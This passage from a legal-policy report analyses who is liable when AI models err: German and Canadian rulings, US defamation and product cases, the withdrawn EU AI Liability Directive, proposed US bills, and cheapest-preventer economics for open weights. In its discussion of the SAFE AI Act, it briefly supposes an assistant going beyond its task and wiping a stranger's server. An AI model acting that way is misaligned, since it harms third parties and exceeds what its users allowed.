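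LG München I's *Endurteil v. 28.05.2026* (2026), a Munich court ruling, gives much fuller reasons. In January 2026, Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, associated a publishing house and its subsidiary with subscription traps. The summary had confused them with unrelated companies, and none of the pages it linked to made that connection. Google argued that users could see from the links that the content came from others and could check it. The court answered that a summary is complete in itself, like a newspaper headline, and that users' ability to check a false statement doesn't excuse it.

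The court held Google directly responsible for the summaries as its own content, so Google couldn't use the protection EU law gives to companies that merely store other people's material. The court also gave Google's freedom of expression less weight than usual, because the opinions in the summary came from an algorithm and expressed nobody's convictions. It left open whether a company has to check such output before anyone complains, since the publishers had already complained to Google. The publishers lost on two of their requests. Google said it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026).

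The third case most resembles the position of an ordinary integrator. The chatbot on a cosmetic clinic's website falsely told visitors that the clinic's two managing doctors were specialists in plastic surgery. An outside firm had built the chatbot, and the clinic said the firm had used only accurate text from the clinic's website. In May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm held the clinic responsible under unfair competition law. The claimant, the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, has published the judgment. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) notes that the court rejected the idea that the chatbot was a third party.

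The clinic had said it didn't control individual answers. But after the complaint it quickly stopped the false claims with a new instruction and a filter for the word "specialist", and the court took this as proof that the clinic had enough control all along. Patients were bound to ask about qualifications, so the clinic should have tested that question before launch. The court didn't rule on cases where a user provokes a false answer with a leading question, a defense Google might have raised about Gemma and Senator Blackburn. CMS reports that the court allowed an appeal to Germany's highest civil court because the legal questions are new.

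In all three cases, the court looked at who presented the statement to the public. Google and xAI had developed their own models, while the clinic had bought its chatbot from a supplier, but this made no difference to the result. An integrator that builds a chatbot on an open model should expect the same treatment as the clinic. None of the courts considered a developer that had only published weights. The Munich court relied on Google's influence over the algorithm and on the fact that Google offered the summaries to users. A developer that only publishes weights influences the algorithm but does not offer its output to users.

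The rulings also don't show that victims would get compensation. All three mainly ordered the company to stop, and the only sum awarded to a claimant for its loss was €260 for the consumer association's warning letter. German courts can order someone to stop making a false statement without proof of fault, but they usually need that proof to award damages.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

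In September 2022, the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive alongside the new product liability rules. The directive would have covered claims that depend on fault. A claimant would still have had to prove that a company broke a duty of care. But if the breach had probably influenced the AI's output, and the output caused the damage, courts could have presumed the link between the breach and the output. For systems that aren't high-risk, such as most coding assistants, the presumption would have applied only where the link was excessively hard to prove. Both businesses and consumers could have used the rules.

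In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. The case for a replacement is that the product directive doesn't help everyone harmed by a model's error. The online shop can't use the directive's presumptions or rules on evidence, and neither can someone who loses a job because a model invented a criminal record. These claimants depend on 27 national laws, which may require them to prove what happened inside a model they can't examine. In a 2025 study for the European Parliament, Andrea Bertolini favoured going further, with strict liability for high-risk AI.

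Opponents can point out that no court has yet decided a case under the product directive, so nobody knows how large the remaining gap is. The German courts also assigned responsibility for chatbots under laws written long before chatbots existed. A second set of presumptions could overlap with the first, and small companies would have to pay lawyers to find out which applied.

The old proposal would have helped less than its supporters sometimes suggest, because it dealt with proof and left each country to decide which losses deserve compensation. The online shop might have found it easier to show that the developer's carelessness caused the wrong price, but a German court could still have refused to compensate a purely financial loss. A replacement meant to help such businesses would also have to harmonise which losses are recoverable, and member states would probably find that harder to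 agree on. The Commission has to review the product liability directive by December 2030, and by then there should be some court judgments to consider.

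## Who is liable in North America when a model's error causes harm?

In the United States and Canada, the company that offers a model's answers to the public is the most likely to be liable for them, but claimants have won little in the best-known cases. A Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger for its chatbot's mistake, but a Georgia court rejected a radio host's defamation suit against OpenAI. Character Technologies and Meta settled suits against them. Members of Congress have proposed several ways to make developers easier to sue, but the newest bills mostly concern catastrophes or the actions of AI agents and would do little about ordinary wrong answers.

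Neither the United States nor Canada has a general law on defective software like the EU's new directive. Courts apply older rules on negligence, product liability and defamation, which vary between states and provinces. The Trump administration wants to rely on those rules. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law would work better than new safety rules. But few precedents show who has to pay when a model causes damage, partly because its developer and the company using it both influence what it does.

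### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt booked flights between Vancouver and Toronto after a death in the family. According to Air Canada's chatbot, passengers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. The chatbot also linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline gave no bereavement refunds after travel. Moffatt relied on the chatbot's answer, but Air Canada refused to refund the fare difference.

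In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation over false information from its chatbot. To win such a claim, a customer must show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it carelessly gave them false information, and that they reasonably relied on the information and suffered a loss as a result. Air Canada argued that it wasn't responsible for information provided by its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers don't have to check one part of a website against another. It awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees.

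The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. Moffatt's conversation with the chatbot took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot probably didn't use a large language model. But the tribunal's reasoning doesn't depend on the technology or who built it, so an airline that ran Kimi or Gemma on its own servers would owe its passengers the same duty of care. The developer of the weights would be much harder to sue, because it would have had no dealings with the passenger and made no statement about fares.

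### When the only loss is money

Moffatt lost only money, and negligence law often doesn't compensate for that. In the United States this limit is called the economic loss rule. If a faulty product injures someone or burns down their house, they can sue its maker for negligence, but a business that only loses profits usually has to rely on its contract. One reason for the rule is that one careless act can cause financial losses for a very large number of people. Another is that businesses can agree in advance who will bear a loss.

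Canada has a similar limit. In 2008 Maple Leaf Foods recalled meat because of a listeria outbreak, and franchisees of the sandwich chain Mr. Sub lost sales. They had no contract with Maple Leaf because they bought its meat through distributors. In 2020 the Supreme Court of Canada rejected their claim five to four. A shop would have a similar problem if it lost money because of a faulty model made by a developer several companies up its supply chain.

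Negligent misrepresentation is an exception to the limit, which is why Moffatt could recover the fare. American courts also recognise it, typically when a company supplies information to guide someone's business decisions and that person relies on it. A company that sells a chatbot for tax advice might fit this description. It's less clear that the seller of a coding assistant does, because the assistant mostly produces code to run rather than information to rely on. An American online shop that lost money because an assistant misplaced a decimal point might therefore be able to claim only under its contract or licence.

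### False statements about people

To win a defamation claim, the claimant has to show that the defendant made a false statement about them to someone else, that the statement was damaging to their reputation, and that the defendant was at fault. In the United States, a private person usually has to prove negligence, while a public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility that it was.

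*Walters v. OpenAI* began in May 2023, when the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by a gun rights group. ChatGPT falsely said the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the group's money. Riehl had access to the real complaint, soon found that the summary was wrong and never published it, but Walters still sued OpenAI.

In May 2025 the Superior Court of Gwinnett County, Georgia, ruled for OpenAI without a trial, for three independent reasons:

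- A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. ChatGPT had told him it couldn't open the document's link, and OpenAI warned users that the model could be wrong.
- Walters had not shown negligence, let alone actual malice. OpenAI had presented evidence of its work to reduce errors, and the court refused to treat offering a model that sometimes makes mistakes as negligence in itself.
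- Walters had suffered no loss that the court could compensate, since the one person who read the statement did not believe it.

The ruling protects OpenAI less than it appears to. If an employer had asked about Walters, believed the answer and refused to hire him, the ruling's first and third reasons would have been much weaker. The Munich court that ruled on Google's AI Overviews gave far less weight to readers' ability to check an answer, but it was deciding whether to stop a false statement, not whether to award damages.

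OpenAI trained, hosted and deployed the model. An independent company that runs downloaded weights would need its own warnings and evidence of care, such as test results. It couldn't rely on OpenAI's warnings, and it could rely on a developer's efforts to reduce errors only if those efforts were a reason for choosing the model. The developer of the weights could argue that it never communicated the statement to anyone, because the statement didn't exist until another company's servers generated it.

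That company might try to use Section 230, a US law that protects websites from liability for content provided by others. It's doubtful that the law covers a statement written by software the company runs itself, though the question is not settled.

Robby Starbuck, the conservative activist whose complaint came up in the Senate hearing about Gemma, sued two developers. He sued Meta in April 2025, alleging that its chatbot, Meta AI, had falsely linked him to the 6 January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Meta settled in August, before any court had ruled on his allegations, and Starbuck agreed to advise the company on political bias in its models.

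His later suit against Google covers Gemma as well as Bard. The court let the suit proceed without deciding whether Google had defamed him.

Meta and Google trained, hosted and deployed the chatbots that Starbuck complained about, but they also publish model weights. Meta AI used Llama, so a copy of Llama run by another company might have generated the same accusation. Starbuck would have had to sue that company over its output and show that the company was at fault. His case against Google relies partly on the fact that he complained before he sued, because a company that knows about a false statement and leaves it in place looks more careless. A complaint to an independent host would have the same effect. A complaint to the developer of downloaded weights is less useful, since the developer can't correct the host's copy.

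### Is an open model a defective component?

American product liability law lets injured people sue over a dangerous design or a missing warning, sometimes without having to prove carelessness. As in Europe, it isn't clear when information counts as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. It also suggested that software might be a product. Code generated by a model is more like an aeronautical chart than an encyclopedia.

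*Garcia v. Character Technologies* applied these ideas to a chatbot, though the case was not about a factual error. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI, and she alleged that the app's design was dangerous to children. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed. The UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites the ruling as one of several in which courts are starting to treat AI systems as products. But the court allowed the product claims only where they concerned the app's design, not the ideas its characters expressed. A claim about a missing age check is therefore a better fit for the ruling than a claim about a wrong drug dose.

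Garcia also sued Google, alleging that it had contributed technology and computing power to Character Technologies, which former Google engineers had founded. The court let her argue that Google was liable as the maker of a component.

Under the component-parts doctrine, a supplier is liable if the component itself was defective and the defect caused the harm, or if the supplier took a substantial part in integrating the component into the finished product and the integration made the product defective. A company that makes a sound general-purpose valve is not usually liable when an engineer puts it in a machine that needs a stronger one.

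In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, so Garcia never had to prove the allegations. The court had ruled only that the allegations were enough for the case to continue.

If an independent company had built a similar app on downloaded weights, it would have been in Character Technologies' position, as the maker of the finished product. The developer of the weights would have been in Google's position, but with a better defence. A developer that has never spoken to the integrator can hardly have helped design its product, so the injured person would have to show that the weights themselves were defective. That's difficult with a general-purpose model, because the same error rate may be harmless in a game and dangerous in a boiler controller. But if the developer worked closely with the integrator, for example if Moonshot's engineers helped adapt Kimi to control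 boilers, the developer could be liable for the result even if the model was sound.

A host that only runs the model provides a service, and product liability law usually doesn't cover services. The host would face a greater risk of liability if the error came from how it compressed or configured the model.

| Case | What the defendant did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Moffatt v. Air Canada | Deployed a chatbot on its website | Passenger won C$812.02 |
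| Walters v. OpenAI | Trained, hosted and deployed the model | OpenAI won |
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | Trained and deployed the model | Most claims went forward, then the parties settled |
| Garcia's claims against Google | Allegedly supplied technology and computing power | Component claim went forward, then the parties settled |
| Starbuck v. Meta | Trained, hosted and deployed the model | Settled without a ruling |
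| Starbuck v. Google | Trained, hosted and deployed the models | Court allowed the suit to proceed |

None of these defendants was an independent company running someone else's published weights.

### Bills that cover ordinary errors

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create federal product liability for AI. According to the Drug & Device Law Blog (2025), the bill would allow suits against developers on four grounds: careless design, careless failure to warn, breaking an express promise about the product, and selling a product in an unreasonably dangerous condition. Its definition of harm includes financial and reputational injury, so it could help both the online shop and someone like Starbuck. Of the bills discussed here, it would do the most for people harmed by ordinary wrong answers.

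It treats integrators more gently than developers. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), a deployer could be liable for misusing a system or changing it without authorisation, but could otherwise ask the court to dismiss the claim if the developer was available and solvent. (The bills call a company that puts a model to use a deployer, which includes most integrators.)

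Senator Blackburn, who complained to Google about Gemma, also has a broad discussion draft from March 2026 that would require developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, 2026).

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published two model bills for state legislatures in July 2026. Its *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would classify advanced models as products under state law and their developers as manufacturers. It would also treat a model's outputs as part of the product, which would weaken the argument that a wrong answer is only information, not a product.

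The bill covers models that could cause death, serious injury or major disruption if they ran without meaningful human control. Someone harmed by such a model could sue over a much smaller injury, such as a minor burn from a boiler. But the bill leaves most other questions to the state's existing product liability law, which usually excludes damage to reputation and purely financial loss, so Walters and the online shop would probably get nothing from it.

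### Bills that cover catastrophes and AI agents

The second model bill, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, would impose strict liability without requiring proof of a defect, but it covers much less. The harm must include at least 100 deaths, serious injury to at least 500 people, significant disruption of critical infrastructure or more than $1 billion in property damage.

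*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) compares frontier AI development to blasting and storing explosives, which the law treats as dangerous even when done carefully. It also argues that victims can't prove a defect when the evidence is inside a developer's laboratory. This argument is weaker for open models because an expert can test the weights, though not the training data or the developer's internal results.

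Deaths, injuries and property damage can reach the thresholds over twelve months instead of in a single event. If a model's mistakes ruined $1,500 of equipment for each of a million people in one year, the $1.5 billion total would qualify. Lost profits and wasted hours, the usual results of a coding assistant's mistakes, would not count as property damage.

The ARCH Act would also not cover many open models. It applies only to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP in a training run, though the institute put that number in brackets for legislators to adjust. By rough estimates, training Kimi K2.5 took about 3% of that much computation and Composer 2.5 about 20%. The product liability bill has the same threshold, but it also covers any company that develops a sufficiently dangerous model, however little computation it used.

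Several proposals followed in Congress in the autumn of 2026:

- Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, under both civil and criminal law, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*.
- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents harm them, as Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports. On the same day, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.
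- Senate negotiators discussed a duty for developers of the most advanced models to design them to prevent catastrophes. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, adds that the government could have blocked a model's release and the developer could have challenged the decision in court. The talks had stalled by late September, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

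Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released the discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December. The draft mainly concerns safety requirements for frontier models, but it would also hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). An assistant going beyond its task and wiping a stranger's server would be a clear example. A false answer to the assistant's own user probably wouldn't be covered, because the user isn't a third party and asked the model to answer.

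| Proposal | Harm covered | Who could be liable |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Injury, property damage, psychological, financial and reputational harm | Developers, and some deployers |
| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | Whatever the state's product liability law covers | Developers, hosts and other distributors, deployers |
| ARCH Act | Catastrophes only | Developers above the compute threshold |
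| Hawley and Murphy's bill | Hacking | Developers and operators of agents |
| CLAIM Act draft | Harm by AI agents to third parties | Developers |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Unintended actions against third parties | Developers |

The federal bills that haven't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

The two model bills also depend on what Congress lets states do. A House draft from June 2026 would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models, while leaving general laws in place, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Ordinary negligence law would have survived, but the ARCH Act might not have, because it declares AI development itself an abnormally dangerous activity. Congress has since moved away from this idea, and Hashim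 and colleagues report that none of the three main House and Senate bills of early December would override stronger state laws.

### Would developers need a licence or pay for other people's fine-tunes?

Some proposed AI safety bills would require developers to get a government licence or make them liable for what strangers do to their models, as critics often warn, but others would not.

The clearest licensing bill is Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, according to Hashim and colleagues. The SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test models and would let the commerce secretary veto a dangerous one, which has much the same effect as a licence when the secretary uses it. The AI LEAD Act and the two model bills would let companies release a model without permission but make them pay if it causes harm.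 The House draft from June mentions licences only for the organisations that audit developers.

These powers are meant for dangerous models. It would be surprising if a regulator refused to approve one because it invented function names.

The warning about fine-tunes is largely accurate for the Future of Life Institute's product liability bill. A developer could escape liability for a modified model only by proving that the modification caused the harm and changed the model in a way the developer couldn't reasonably have foreseen. Routine fine-tuning doesn't count, nor does any change the developer should have known the release would make possible. Since developers publish weights so that people can modify them, this defense would rarely succeed. If someone fine-tuned Kimi on bad medical data and the result recommended a fatal dose, Moonshot might have to argue that it couldn't have expected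 anyone to do this.

However, the base model's developer would not necessarily pay for everything. The claimant would still have to prove that the model was defective and that the developer's own acts or omissions were a direct enough cause of the harm. The court would then divide the cost between the companies according to how much each contributed, what it knew and how close it was to the harm.

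The ARCH Act would make a developer of open weights strictly liable, but only for catastrophes that the developer could reasonably have foreseen. This liability would last for five years after release and cover models that other people derive from the weights. The AI LEAD Act is closer to what open developers want, because it can place liability on a deployer that makes unauthorised changes. But that rule would be hard to apply to a model under the MIT licence, which authorises every change.

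### The cheapest preventer

Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) is the source of a common economic argument about who should be liable. Accidents and their prevention both cost money, so the law should place liability on whoever can prevent an accident most cheaply. That party will then pay for prevention whenever it costs less than the harm, which keeps society's total losses as low as possible.

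Suppose 200 integrators use the same open model in their coding assistants. The model has two faults, and each will cause $2 million of harm a year unless someone prevents it. Suppose also that any preventive measure works perfectly. All the figures are invented.

| Fault | Cost if the developer retrains the model | Cost if all 200 integrators add a check | Cheapest preventer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invents package names | $400,000 | $200,000 ($1,000 each for a registry lookup) | Integrators |
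| Recommends an insecure encryption setting | $400,000 | $4 million ($20,000 each for expert review) | Developer |

If the law made integrators liable for the encryption fault, they wouldn't prevent it, because a review would cost each of them $20,000 and each one's share of the harm would be only $10,000. People would then suffer $2 million of harm that the developer could have prevented for $400,000.

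The integrators would be better off paying the developer $2,000 each to retrain the model. If such deals were easy to make, it would matter much less whom the law held liable, an idea economists associate with Ronald Coase. But a company can download an open model without telling anyone, so the developer may not know who the integrators are. Each integrator would also benefit from the retraining even if only the others paid for it. The developer of a closed model already has a contract with every customer and can include the cost of retraining in its price.

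The Future of Life Institute uses a version of Calabresi's argument in the findings of its product liability bill, where it contends that frontier developers are best placed to prevent harm because only they have access to the design choices, training data, test results and control mechanisms. This describes closed models well. When the weights are public, integrators can also test and retrain the model, and the developer no longer controls the copies.

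The argument is also hard to apply, because a court has to work out after an accident who could have prevented it most cheaply, and the companies' lawyers will supply most of the cost estimates. A rule that developers always pay, or that integrators always do, would be easier to apply but would make the wrong party liable for one of the two faults in the table.

### Release that can't be undone

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the party that can prevent harm at the lowest cost may change, because the developer can no longer fix a fault for everyone at once.

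There is still a reason for a developer's liability to continue after release. A developer that expects to pay for later faults has an incentive to look for them while it can still fix them cheaply. The ARCH Act's five-year limit keeps some of that incentive without making a developer liable forever for files it can't recall. But the limit is crude, since it is the same for a model that nobody has used for four years as for one that hospitals still depend on.

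Liability is harder to defend as a way to prevent errors when people have already downloaded the weights. The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill would apply to harm that occurs after it takes effect, whenever the developer released the model. A developer that published weights in 2024 can't go back and test them more carefully, so liability for those weights would prevent few errors, though compensating victims may still be fair.

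Once a fault is widely known, integrators may be able to prevent the harm it causes at lower cost than developers can. If a developer has published a correction and a company keeps using the old weights for two years, a court could reasonably make that company pay for most of the harm.

### Developers outside a court's reach

In spring 2026 the strongest open models came from Chinese developers, and liability gives them no incentive to reduce errors if nobody can make them pay. An American court can hear a case against a foreign company only if the company has enough connection with the place where the claimant sues. After a motorcycle accident in California, a Taiwanese maker of tyre tubes tried to recover money from its Japanese valve supplier. The US Supreme Court held in *Asahi Metal Industry v. Superior Court* (1987) that California's courts could not hear that claim. An American integrator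 that tried to recover its losses from the foreign developer of a base model might face the same objection.

A developer that sells API access to Americans is easier to sue than one that only posts model files on Hugging Face. The AI LEAD Act would help plaintiffs a little by requiring foreign developers to appoint an agent in the United States to receive legal papers. But a plaintiff who wins a judgment against a Chinese developer may still be unable to collect it, because Chinese courts enforce American judgments only occasionally.

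The bills have very different results when the developer is out of reach. Under the AI LEAD Act, an integrator can't have the case against it dismissed if the developer is unavailable. Under the Future of Life Institute's product liability bill, any company whose conduct helped cause the harm can be made to pay for all of it. If a foreign developer was responsible for 70% of a $1 million loss and an American integrator for 30%, the integrator would pay the full $1 million and probably never recover the developer's $700,000 share. The ARCH Act exempts integrators, so victims of a catastrophe caused by an unreachable developer's model would have to rely on other laws.

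Making the integrator pay for harm encourages it to test a foreign model carefully or to choose a developer it could sue. It also adds a liability cost to using a free model. That cost might be a few dollars a month for an assistant that suggests code to hobbyists, but for a system that controls boilers it could exceed the savings from using an open model.

### Integrators that can't pay

A small integrator may be within a court's reach but unable to pay the damages. Suppose one has $500,000 in assets and sells a product with a 1% yearly chance of causing $10 million of harm. The expected harm is $100,000 a year, so it would be worth spending $20,000 on a test that removed the risk. But the integrator can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $5,000 a year, and it will skip the test if it considers nothing else.

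If the developer is jointly liable, victims can claim from it too, and it has a reason to care who uses its model. A closed developer can require customers to carry insurance or cut off careless ones. An open developer can't do either, and because it gives the weights away, it can't raise prices to cover the risk. It is therefore likely to test more before release, restrict the licence or stop publishing weights.

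Compulsory insurance for high-risk products would deal with the problem more directly. An insurer that expected to pay for a $10 million accident would want to see the results of the $20,000 test. But insurers would need data on how often such products fail, and very few companies publish that.

### Contracts that move the cost

Even if a law places liability on the developer, a contract can move the cost back to the integrator. An indemnity clause goes further than a disclaimer because it requires the integrator to reimburse the developer if a third party sues the developer. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences don't require every user to indemnify the developer, so indemnities are mainly a concern in paid contracts and custom terms.

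The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill would void any clause that makes another company in the chain indemnify a frontier developer for liability under the bill. It would also void terms that waive or limit claims under the bill, which could include the "as is" clause in an MIT licence. The institute argues that developers impose these terms on smaller companies that have little ability to test the model or make it safer. This objection is good when a five-person company must accept a closed developer's standard terms or go without the model.

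The case for the bill is less convincing when the developer and its customer are both large. A bank with its own testing team might be able to prevent errors in its payment system most cheaply, and might accept the risk in return for a lower price. Calabresi's argument would favour allowing that agreement. The bill would void it along with the unfair ones, and the developer would probably charge the bank more or refuse to sell it the model for payments.
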